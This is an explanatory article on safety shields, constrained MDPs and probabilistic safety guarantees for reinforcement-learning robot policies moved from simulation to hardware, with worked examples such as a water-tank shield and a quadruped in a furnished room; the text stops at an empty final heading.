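# Safety shields and generalisation guarantees for reinforcement-learning policies moved from simulation to the real world

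## Reinforcement learning, simulators and what it means to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually comes to favour actions that score well. Roboticists use the method to teach machines to walk, fly and handle objects, usually in a simulator because repeated crashes would soon break a real robot. The trained program then has to work in a physical world that the simulator only approximates, where a crash can injure someone. Engineers keep it safe there mainly with shields, which check the robot's actions while it runs, and mathematical guarantees, which bound how often or how badly it can fail in conditions it did not meet in training.

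### A robot in a furnished room

A four-legged robot might have to walk from the door of a furnished room to the far wall without touching anything. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in which a real quadruped found its way through indoor spaces using a colour camera.

The state is everything about the robot and the room that affects what happens next, including where the body is, how fast each joint is turning and where the chairs stand. The robot never has the full state, only an observation, which is whatever its sensors deliver at that moment. A camera at knee height, for example, cannot see what is behind the sofa. An action is the command the robot issues at each time step. For instance, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained humanoid robots that send out new target joint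 positions 50 times a second. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the observation to the action. The reward is the number that scores each step, such as the distance gained towards the far wall.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. If the robot has only observations, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and the ideal policy acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states built up from past observations and actions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) notes that practical work often uses a compact list of features taken straight from the sensors instead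 of a belief.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the rewards of a whole run:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value when $\gamma = 0.99$ and almost none when $\gamma = 0.9$. Later collisions are discounted in the same way, which is one reason the discount factor comes up again in the discussion of safety.

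### Why the training happens in a simulator

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that a legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to develop a stable gait. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous operation, with the joints wearing out and a person standing by to pick the robot up. A graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. The title of *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) suggests how much training time has fallen.

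Besides saving money and time, a simulator lets a robot learn from unsafe interactions that would be catastrophic in reality, as *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) observes. Our quadruped can walk into a simulated glass cabinet ten thousand times and learn from the collisions without breaking anything. A designer can also simulate on demand a shove or slip that a real robot might meet only once a year.

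A policy trained in simulation can work well on a real robot. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a Unitree Go1 quadruped with no further learning. The policy followed speed commands about as well as the robot's built-in controller and recovered better from large disturbances.

But every simulator differs from reality, and roboticists call the difference the sim-to-real gap. Hsu and colleagues divide it into dynamics, perception and the configuration of the environment, or in plainer words how things move, what the sensors report and what the room contains. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues supplies examples of each:

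- Dynamics: simulators rarely model the battery, whose voltage sags under load, so a real leg may push off with less force than the simulated one did.
- Sensing: depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, and their errors depend on distance and surface, while many simulators just add random noise of a fixed size.
- Surroundings: simulated scenes tend to have clean layouts and simplified shapes. Real rooms have trailing cables, and somebody has moved the chair.

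Aljalbout and colleagues divide the problem more finely, with separate categories for motors and system design. They also distinguish the gap between simulation and reality from the drop in a given policy's performance when it is moved to the real world. A policy that tolerates differences can lose little performance even if it was trained in a rather poor simulator, but one that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors can score very well in training and be dangerous in the real world.

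### Three meanings of "safe"

Everyone agrees that the quadruped should not hit the furniture, but people disagree about how to specify that requirement. The usual starting point is a failure set $F$, the states the system must never enter, which here means every state in which some part of the robot touches an obstacle. Hsu and colleagues describe the set with a margin function, such as the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which also measures how close the robot is to failing.

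The strictest demand is that the robot never enters the failure set at all:

$$s_t \notin F \quad \text{for every } t \geq 0$$

This is harder than avoiding contact one step at a time. A robot trotting at full speed towards a table ten centimetres away has not failed yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure for all time. Once the robot leaves this set, failure is unavoidable, even if the crash comes a second later. If the dynamics are partly random, the corresponding requirement is that the robot avoid failure for all time with probability one.

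A weaker demand tolerates failure in a small fraction of runs. Over a run of $T$ steps,

$$\Pr\left(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \leq T\right) \leq \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, at most one crossing in a hundred may involve any contact. Researchers call this a joint chance constraint, where "joint" means that it covers the whole run.

The most common formulation in reinforcement learning research limits an average. The designer assigns each step a cost $c$, say 1 while the robot is touching something and 0 otherwise, and requires

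$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq d$$

An MDP with this requirement is called a constrained MDP. The policy must maximise its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below the limit $d$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this formulation to its mathematical convenience. The cost has the same form as the return, so methods for learning one also work for the other. Chance constraints are much harder to optimise directly. Mestres and colleagues, whose theory covers both kinds of constraint, found that training on the probability tended to stall, possibly because the signal is so sparse. They used a cumulative cost in their robot experiments.

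A limit on expected cost can also enforce the chance constraint. The probability of at least one contact never exceeds the expected number of steps spent in contact, so keeping that undiscounted number below $\delta$ also keeps the failure probability below $\delta$. The converse fails because the expected number also depends on how long each contact lasts. If the quadruped gets wedged against a cabinet for 100 steps in one crossing out of a thousand and otherwise walks without contact, its failure probability is only 0.001, but its expected number of contact steps is 0.1.

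Discounting can make the cost limit surprisingly lax. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the limit is $d = 0.1$. The quick way across the room runs between the table and the sofa, and a policy that takes it brushes the table leg in 16 crossings out of 100, each time for a single step, at step 50. A cost at step 50 is multiplied by $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, so the expected discounted cost is $0.16 \times 0.605 \approx 0.097$, which meets the constraint. But the policy hits the table in about one crossing in six, which breaks the rule "never enter the failure set" and would also break a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.1$.

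Massiani and colleagues give a starker example, with a discount factor of 0.1 and a cost limit of 0.01. The agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a rewarded action that leads to failure on the next step. Discounting reduces the cost of that failure to 0.1, so a policy can choose the rewarded action with probability 0.1 and still meet the limit. That is ten times the failure rate a hasty reader might infer from the limit. The optimal policy for the constrained problem takes this risk, because good optimisation uses the whole allowance when exceeding the limit would earn more reward.

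Averages also hide the spread between runs. In a small MDP from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the best policy under a limit that must hold with probability one took exactly five units of damage in every episode. Under a limit on expected damage, the best policy's damage varied widely between episodes. Controlling the average may be appropriate for a delivery fleet whose owner pays for scratched table legs, but it seems inadequate for a robot near a toddler.

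### Why a penalty in the reward is not a guarantee

A simple alternative to a constraint is to subtract points for collisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even a penalty of 100 points may not stop a robot from choosing to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Suppose that, in the furnished room, going through the gap beside the sofa adds 15 points of reward but carries a 10% chance of collision. The expected penalty is 10 points, so the best policy goes through the gap. Doubling the penalty to 200 raises the expected penalty to 20 points, and the best policy takes the long way round. But in a second room, where the same route carries a 5% risk, the expected penalty is 10 points again and the best policy goes through the gap. With a fixed penalty, the number of collisions therefore depends on everything else in the room.

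Sometimes no fixed penalty weight can reproduce the solution to a constrained problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this by minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees, subject to $\sin x \leq \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ for some fixed weight $c$. Any weight below 1 gives 90 degrees, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives 0 degrees, which satisfies the limit but is far more cautious than necessary. At exactly 1 the two extremes tie, so no weight yields 30 degrees. A robot trained this way might switch from forcing its way through a doorway to stopping in front of it, with no useful behaviour in between.

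Penalties for failure are still reasonable to try. Massiani and colleagues proved that when the dynamics are deterministic and states from which failure is unavoidable lead to it within a bounded time, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure whenever possible and performs the task as well as that constraint permits. They also cite a benchmark on which penalty methods outperformed a well-known algorithm for constrained MDPs.

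The theorem is hard to apply because designers often cannot compute the threshold. The threshold can also be enormous, since its formula contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, where $T_f$ is the longest time a robot can take to fail once failure is unavoidable. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a crash 50 steps after failure becomes unavoidable, that factor is about 190. The theorem also applies only to exactly optimal controllers, which neural-network training is not guaranteed to find. Finally, it covers only the requirement of zero failures, not a nonzero allowed risk. In the two-action example above, a penalty below 10 makes certain failure optimal, a penalty above 10 makes it optimal never to fail, and a penalty of exactly 10 makes every mixture equally good, including those that exceed the allowed risk.

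Experiments on robots support the practical complaint. Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to squat without lowering its body below 0.4 metres. Ordinary training with a safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. When they raised the penalties for a drone that had to dodge obstacles, training became unstable.

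Stating the limit as a constraint makes it possible to check whether a policy meets it, but does not close the sim-to-real gap. A policy can keep its expected cost below $d$ in the simulator and still exceed $d$ in the real world.

### Shields, and what to ask of a guarantee

A shield checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. In the furnished room, it would leave the quadruped's policy in control until a proposed step would make a collision unavoidable, and would then switch to a backup policy designed only to avoid failure.

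How much we can trust such a component depends on what its designers have proved about it. The phrase "provably safe" covers a wide range of claims, which a reader can tell apart by asking four questions.

The guarantee may rule out any contact at all, contact in more than a fraction $\delta$ of runs, or an average cost above $d$. The table-leg example shows how much this choice matters.

A failure probability might be an average over sensor noise in one particular room, over random starting positions, or over rooms drawn from some collection. A robot that crosses ninety-nine rooms perfectly but hits the glass table in the hundredth every time has an average failure rate of 1% across those rooms, so a low average does not guarantee that the robot is safe in any particular room.

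A guarantee computed from data can fail if the data happen to be unrepresentative, so it has its own probability of being wrong, separate from the robot's failure rate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two. Its theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness in the learning process, every policy the method selects to run keeps its *expected* cost within the limit. Even then, a single run can exceed the limit.

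A safety guarantee holds only under the assumptions of its proof, which may include an accurate model of the dynamics, a known bound on the simulator's error, or test rooms that resemble those where the policy will be deployed. Mestres and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their method keeps the constraint violation within a calculable bound throughout training. They then reported that their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of trial runs and the size of the learning steps. Their drone did avoid the obstacles, but this result is only experimental evidence, because the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

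## Shields computed from a known model

If engineers can list everything the world might do next, they can compute a shield before the robot acts and prove that the robot will never break a given rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) worked out how to do this for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, taking the idea from *Shield Synthesis* (2015), which attached shields to reactive systems such as hardware designs. A program takes a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, finds every situation from which the controller can still avoid breaking the rule, and builds a shield that blocks any action that might lead out of those situations.

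### The rule and the model

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A learning program operates the valve and tries to save energy, without knowing beforehand how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

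The limits on the water level describe a failure set like the one in the furnished room. The valve rule is different, because whether the valve may close now depends on when it last moved. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore write their rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Half of the valve rule reads

$$G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

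Here $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The method accepts only safety rules, which are rules where any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. For example, "never overflow" is a safety rule, but "eventually reach the far wall" is not, because a robot that has not arrived yet might still arrive later.

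A standard algorithm turns such a formula into a safety automaton, a state machine that follows events step by step and enters an error state when an event breaks the rule. For the valve, six safe states are enough: open for one second, two seconds, or three or more, and closed for the same durations. Switching the valve too early leads to the error state.

The model of the environment is a second automaton, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It records what can follow each action, but not how likely each outcome is. In the tank, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres in a second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre with the valve closed. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment can do, though it may also include things that never happen. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. The tank's abstraction omits the heater,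 so the shield deals only with water levels and valve timing, while the learner can discover how to save energy.

### Solving the game by hand

The next step pairs each state of the rule with each state of the abstraction. If we count water in whole litres, a combined state consists of a level from 1 to 99, the valve setting, and how long that setting has lasted. That makes 594 states, plus those in which a rule has already been broken.

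The algorithm treats these states as positions in a two-player safety game. The controller chooses the valve setting, and its opponent, the environment, chooses any change in level that the abstraction allows. The controller wins if the game never reaches a failure. A strategy that wins against every choice the environment can make therefore avoids failure however the water flows.

The states from which the controller can always win form the winning region. It is a worst-case version, for a finite model, of the viability kernel described earlier. The algorithm finds it by starting with all states that break no rule and repeatedly deleting those from which the opponent can force play into a deleted state:

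$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_i \,\}$$

The set can only shrink, so the process eventually stops. For the tank it takes two rounds:

| Valve setting and duration | Levels deleted in round 1 | Levels deleted in round 2 | Winning levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 1 second | 98–99 | 96–97 | 1–95 |
| Open, 2 seconds | 98–99 | none | 1–97 |
| Open, 3 seconds or more | none | none | 1–99 |
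| Closed, 1 second | 1 | 2 | 3–99 |
| Closed, 2 seconds | 1 | none | 2–99 |
| Closed, 3 seconds or more | none | none | 1–99 |

If the tank holds 98 litres and the valve opened one or two seconds ago, the valve must stay open for another second. The level may then rise by 2 litres to 100, so round 1 deletes both states. At 96 litres, one second after the valve opened, nothing can go wrong in the next second, but the level may then be 98 with the valve open for two seconds. Round 1 deleted that state, so round 2 deletes this one too. Round 3 deletes nothing more.

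The shield follows from the table. If the valve has been closed long enough to move, the shield allows it to open only at 93 litres or below, because opening it may add 2 litres within a second and the level must then be at most 95. The shield allows the valve to close only at 4 litres or above, because the tank may lose 1 litre in the first second and must then still hold 3. Alshiekh and colleagues obtained the same two thresholds by computer from a game with 602 states.

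### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

The same winning region yields two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. With 95 litres in the tank and the valve closed, the list contains only "keep closed". A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the policy chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the policy proposes opening the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed.

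A pre-shield needs a policy that can take the list of safe actions into account, whereas a post-shield can be added to a finished policy that wasn't designed for one. This is useful if the policy came from another team or has already been through months of testing. Alshiekh and colleagues let the policy rank several actions, so that corrections stay close to its original choice. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses its own only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

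Engineers were already using trusted components to supervise untrusted ones. Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha presented in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the state and switches to a simpler, verified controller when keeping the first one in control could soon cause a violation.

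In the original Simplex design, engineers must build that safe controller and prove it works, whereas the game algorithm finds the safe actions itself. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, add that Simplex replaces an unsafe choice with one particular action, while a shield can let the policy pick any safe one. Shields can also enforce rules about timing, such as the three-second rule for the valve. Even so, many later shields work much like Simplex and hand control to a backup policy.

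### What the proof guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the environment, the shield and the learner can never together produce a sequence of events that breaks the rule. This is the strictest kind of safety because it holds in every run rather than on average. The guarantee has no confidence level because the shield is calculated rather than estimated from a sample of data.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system starts in the winning region. Every state there has at least one action that keeps all possible next states in the region, and the shield allows only such actions. The next state is therefore also in the region, and the same argument applies at every later step.

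This argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions. The guarantee is the same for a fully trained network, one that has barely started training, or a random number generator, so an engineer can replace the learning algorithm without repeating the proof.

Alshiekh and colleagues also proved a second property, which they call minimal interference, because a shield that never let the robot move might be safe too. The shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction would then have a nonzero chance of causing a violation, whatever the learner did afterwards. This makes the shield as permissive as the abstraction allows, but a crude abstraction can still rule out many safe actions. For example, if the real inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, the valve could safely open at 96 litres, but the shield forbids opening it above 93 because the model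 includes inflows of up to 2 litres per second.

An abstraction that omits something the environment does is much more dangerous. Suppose a plumber fits a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres per second, but the shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres. If no water flows out, the 100-litre tank would have to hold 102 litres three seconds later, so it overflows. The safety proof is still correct for the modelled tank, but it doesn't apply to the tank with the new pump.

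The shield stops blocking actions once an observation contradicts the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, since the controller only has to work in environments that match the model. The game then enters what they call a "paradise state", where the controller cannot formally lose, so every action counts as safe. In a real machine, the same event would be a good reason to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop.

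The abstraction for our quadruped might allow only two outcomes when the robot is commanded to step forward, moving one cell forward or staying where it is. A rug that slides sideways would break that assumption. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls a model conformant if it covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and stresses that hard guarantees depend on having one. It also points out that the sensors must report the state to within a known error. If the camera fails to detect a glass table, for example, the shield cannot keep the robot away from it.

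### How a shield changes what the robot learns

Krasowski and colleagues sorted the published methods into three groups by how they alter the robot's action. Suppose the quadruped's policy assigns probability 0.5 to stepping forward, 0.3 to stepping left and 0.2 to stepping right, and stepping forward is unsafe.

- Masking removes the unsafe action and rescales the rest, so the robot goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4.
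- Replacement lets the policy choose and substitutes a safe action if the choice is unsafe. With a random substitute, the robot goes left with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.45. The substitute can also be a fixed fallback, such as stopping.
- Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. It suits continuous commands: if the policy requests 1.2 metres per second and the safe maximum is 0.8, the robot walks at 0.8.

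If $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 for a verified safe action and 0 otherwise, masking changes the policy $\pi$ to

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Projection replaces every unsafe action with one on the edge of the safe set, so the robot tries those borderline actions unusually often. Krasowski and colleagues found that a borderline action often left few safe actions for the next step, and that a short run of unsafe proposals could leave the shield with very few options. Small numerical errors sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable. Masking is easy with a short list of actions but awkward with continuous ones. Krasowski and colleagues' continuous version works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the box of all actions.

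Replacement and projection also make it unclear which action to credit with a reward. Suppose the policy proposes stepping forward, the shield makes the robot step left, and the robot earns a reward. The training program can record the reward under the executed action, but some algorithms, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy, and the step left came from the shield. Recording the proposed action preserves that assumption, but the policy may then come to favour stepping forward, because the shield always turns it into a harmless action. The program can also record the proposed action with a penalty for needing correction, or record both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

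In theory, a learning algorithm can still converge when a shield is in place. Alshiekh and colleagues showed that the environment and the shield together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. The learner must be able to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, and the shield's rule for choosing substitute actions must not change over time.

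### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four kinds of simulated task. In a 9-by-9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A 15-by-9 grid added a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second, and only the unshielded learners received negative rewards. In the smaller grid, a learner trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the top score.

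In the larger grid, only one shielded learner found the best route. Its shield accepted a ranking of three actions and gave no penalty for corrections. The other shielded learners were safe but settled on slower routes.

The remaining tasks were a car driving around a block, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In Seaquest the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing, without affecting the score. In the water tank task, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. A shield can speed up learning because it leaves fewer actions to try.

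Krasowski and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that flies in a vertical plane. They tested five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each configuration. All three ways of altering actions used the same set of safe states, so differences in the results came from the method of intervention. The drone was the harder task. The results below are for four of the algorithms, trained with credit going to the proposed action and then tested over 30 episodes. Higher rewards are better.

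| Algorithm | Violation rate without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with random replacement | Reward with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The violation rate was zero in every configuration with a shield. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement gave the highest reward during training and intervened less often than projection. With SAC, for example, projection altered 52% of the actions, while random replacement altered only 5%.

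PPO performed poorly when training recorded the executed action. With continuous actions and random replacement, the shield still intervened in 86% of steps after training, and the reward was −0.43. Recording the proposed action with a penalty reduced interventions to 10% and raised the reward to −0.28. TD3, which is designed to learn from data produced by older policies, did slightly better with the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and recording the executed action only with algorithms like TD3.

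The violation rates above 0.9 probably overstate the shields' value over a well-designed unshielded learner. The drone's reward favoured hovering near a target with small commands and had no separate penalty for leaving the safe set. The discrete version of PPO also did well without a shield. The simulated gusts came from the same range that the shield's model assumed, so the zero violation rates confirm that the shields were implemented correctly but are not evidence of safety in real wind.

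### Training with the shield on or off

Because crashes in a simulator do no damage, a designer could train without a shield and add one only for deployment. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues compared training with and without a shield in a two-player version of the game Snake. They trained one policy without a shield, one with a shield, and two with "informed" shields, which also deducted 100 points for every blocked action. They then played 1,000 games with each policy, with and without a shield. All these shields allowed some risk of collision, and the next section explains how such shields work. The permissive informed shield blocked an action only if the risk exceeded 50%, while the others, including the one used in the test games, had a threshold of 1%.

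| How the policy was trained | Wins with a shield | Wins without a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, strict | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, permissive | 925 | 741 |

Training with a shield made the policy dependent on it. A policy that never experiences a collision has little chance to learn what causes one, and penalties for blocked actions only partly made up for this. Alshiekh and colleagues also say that the shield must remain active after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. With the shield on, all four policies won about equally often, so at least in this game, waiting until after training to add the shield barely affected the win rate. Shielded training matters more when the robot learns on real hardware, because crashes during training are then real.

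### The size of the model

According to *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), the time needed to solve a safety game grows only in proportion to the number of states plus the number of possible moves between them. But each new thing that can move multiplies the number of states. If we divide our furnished room into 400 cells, the robot's position alone gives 400 states. One person walking about raises that to 160,000, two people to 64 million and three to more than 25 billion. Modelling the robot's body with twelve joints, at only ten positions each, gives a trillion combinations before we include the joints' speeds.

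Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues cite an earlier shield that took about six hours to compute for a setting comparable to their Snake game, even though it looked only ten steps ahead and treated the opponents one at a time. Their own method runs during the game and analyses only the situations that could arise soon. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps and averaged more than 10 seconds near 30. This shield cannot guard against dangers beyond its horizon, and the player may have to wait for the calculation to finish. It might therefore suit a warehouse robot with a long corridor ahead of it, but probably not a quadruped that has just tripped and must react immediately.

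Designers can also make the abstraction coarser. The shield for the simulated car received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. We could similarly reduce the quadruped to a dot on a floor plan, provided that something else guarantees that its legs will move it along the planned path. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) works with continuous states and actions instead of a finite grid.

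### Building the model automatically

Someone still has to write the model, usually in a specialist language that few reinforcement-learning researchers know. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) automates this step for grid worlds. Its library MiniGridSafe adds slippery floors and moving opponents to a popular collection of small test environments, and translates each environment into a formal model with one function call. A second library, tempestpy, computes pre-shields or post-shields from that model and connects them to standard training software.

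The experiments compared shielded and unshielded training in two environments, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping. Because of the slips, the shields tolerated a small risk, either 1% or 0.1%. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

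In the second environment, an opponent patrolled the route to the goal, and the shield allowed the agent no risk of being caught. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to evade it, so its reward stayed low and the number of captures kept rising. The opponent followed a fixed patrol, but the shield's model allowed it to move adversarially. This conservative abstraction did not prevent the agent from learning the task.

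The tool still stores every state individually, which restricts it to small environments. Its models are accurate because the grid world is a program and the library generates the model from the same definition, an advantage that does not carry over to robots. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add automatic translation for Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator. A shield built that way would protect the robot from the dangers the simulator represents, but it would also inherit the simulator's errors, including those about batteries and rugs.

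## Shields that allow a small probability of failure

A shield that rules out every possible failure can block almost all of a robot's actions. Suppose our quadruped's feet slip on the rug once in a thousand steps, and a slip can carry it into a glass cabinet. Every step near the cabinet then has some chance of ending in contact, so a classical shield, the kind described in the previous section, blocks them all. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in a small grid world with slippery cells and a pit. The test policy fell into the pit in one run out of eight, and the classical shield prevented these falls by blocking 98% of the policy's actions.

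A shield can instead let the robot fail with a small probability $\nu$, as in a chance constraint. The model must then include the probability of each outcome as well as the list of outcomes. Most of these shields take the probabilities as given, but the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates them while the robot explores.

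### The smallest achievable risk

The danger of a state depends partly on what the robot does next. Shields therefore use the minimal failure probability, which is the chance of ever entering the failure set $F$ if the robot behaves as safely as possible from now on:

$$V_{\min}(s) = \min_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left(\text{the robot ever enters } F \mid \text{it starts in } s\right)$$

This probability is 1 for states in $F$. For every other state it satisfies

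$$V_{\min}(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

The risk of a state is the average risk of its possible next states, under the action that minimises this average.

Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Suppose the quadruped is on the rug. If it walks on, it hits the table with probability 0.1, reaches clear floor with probability 0.4 and stays on the rug with probability 0.5. If it jumps aside, it hits the sofa with probability 0.3 and otherwise lands on clear floor, where it can stand still at no risk. Starting from a guess of 0 for the rug, the successive values are 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875. They approach the true answer of 0.2, which the robot achieves by walking on.

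All of these values are too low, which matters if the program stops early. With a limit of 0.18, a shield that used the third value would accept a state whose real risk is 0.2. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses interval iteration, which also approaches the answer from above. With a starting guess of 1, the upper values for the rug are 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and so on. The program can stop when the two sequences are close together, and the shield uses the upper value.

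### Limiting the risk of each action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the failure probability if the robot takes action $a$ now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Their $\delta$-shield allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \leq V_{\min}(s)$$

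Here $\delta$ is a setting between 0 and 1, not the limit on the failure probability. With $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, with $\delta = 0.5$ it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows every action. The shield always allows the safest action, so the robot always has at least one action available.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, using a probabilistic model of the ghosts learned from observing them in small mazes. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, because over an unlimited time the chance of failure is often 1 whatever the player does, and errors in the learned model accumulate. During 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the proportion of wins from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts it rose from 4% to 40%, and with three only from 1% to 7%. With four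 ghosts the player never won, with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from encircling it. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

These are large improvements, but the shield does not limit the total risk. Heck and colleagues show this with a small example, adapted here to the furnished room. To leave the room, the quadruped must pass through a narrow doorway, with a 10% chance of hitting the frame. On the way it comes to two optional shortcuts, one after the other, each with its own 10% chance of a collision. The limit on the total failure probability is 10%, which the robot can meet by skipping both shortcuts.

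Take $\delta = 0.5$. At the first shortcut, the safest behaviour has a risk of 0.1. Taking the shortcut and behaving safely afterwards has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Half of 0.19 is 0.095, which is below 0.1, so the shield allows the shortcut. The numbers are the same at the second shortcut, so the shield allows that one too. A policy that takes both fails with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, nearly three times the limit.

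Each check assumes that the robot will behave safely from the next step onwards, but the shield does not enforce this. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could violate the safety rule with high probability. They considered judging each action by the worst behaviour that could follow it, but this could block every action in some states.

The $\delta$-shield can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, $V_{\min}(s)$ is 0, and the shield blocks every action with any risk unless $\delta$ is 0. In all of Heck and colleagues' test problems, a risk-free policy existed, so the $\delta$-shield acted exactly like a classical shield. They therefore also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

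### Computing the risk while the robot moves

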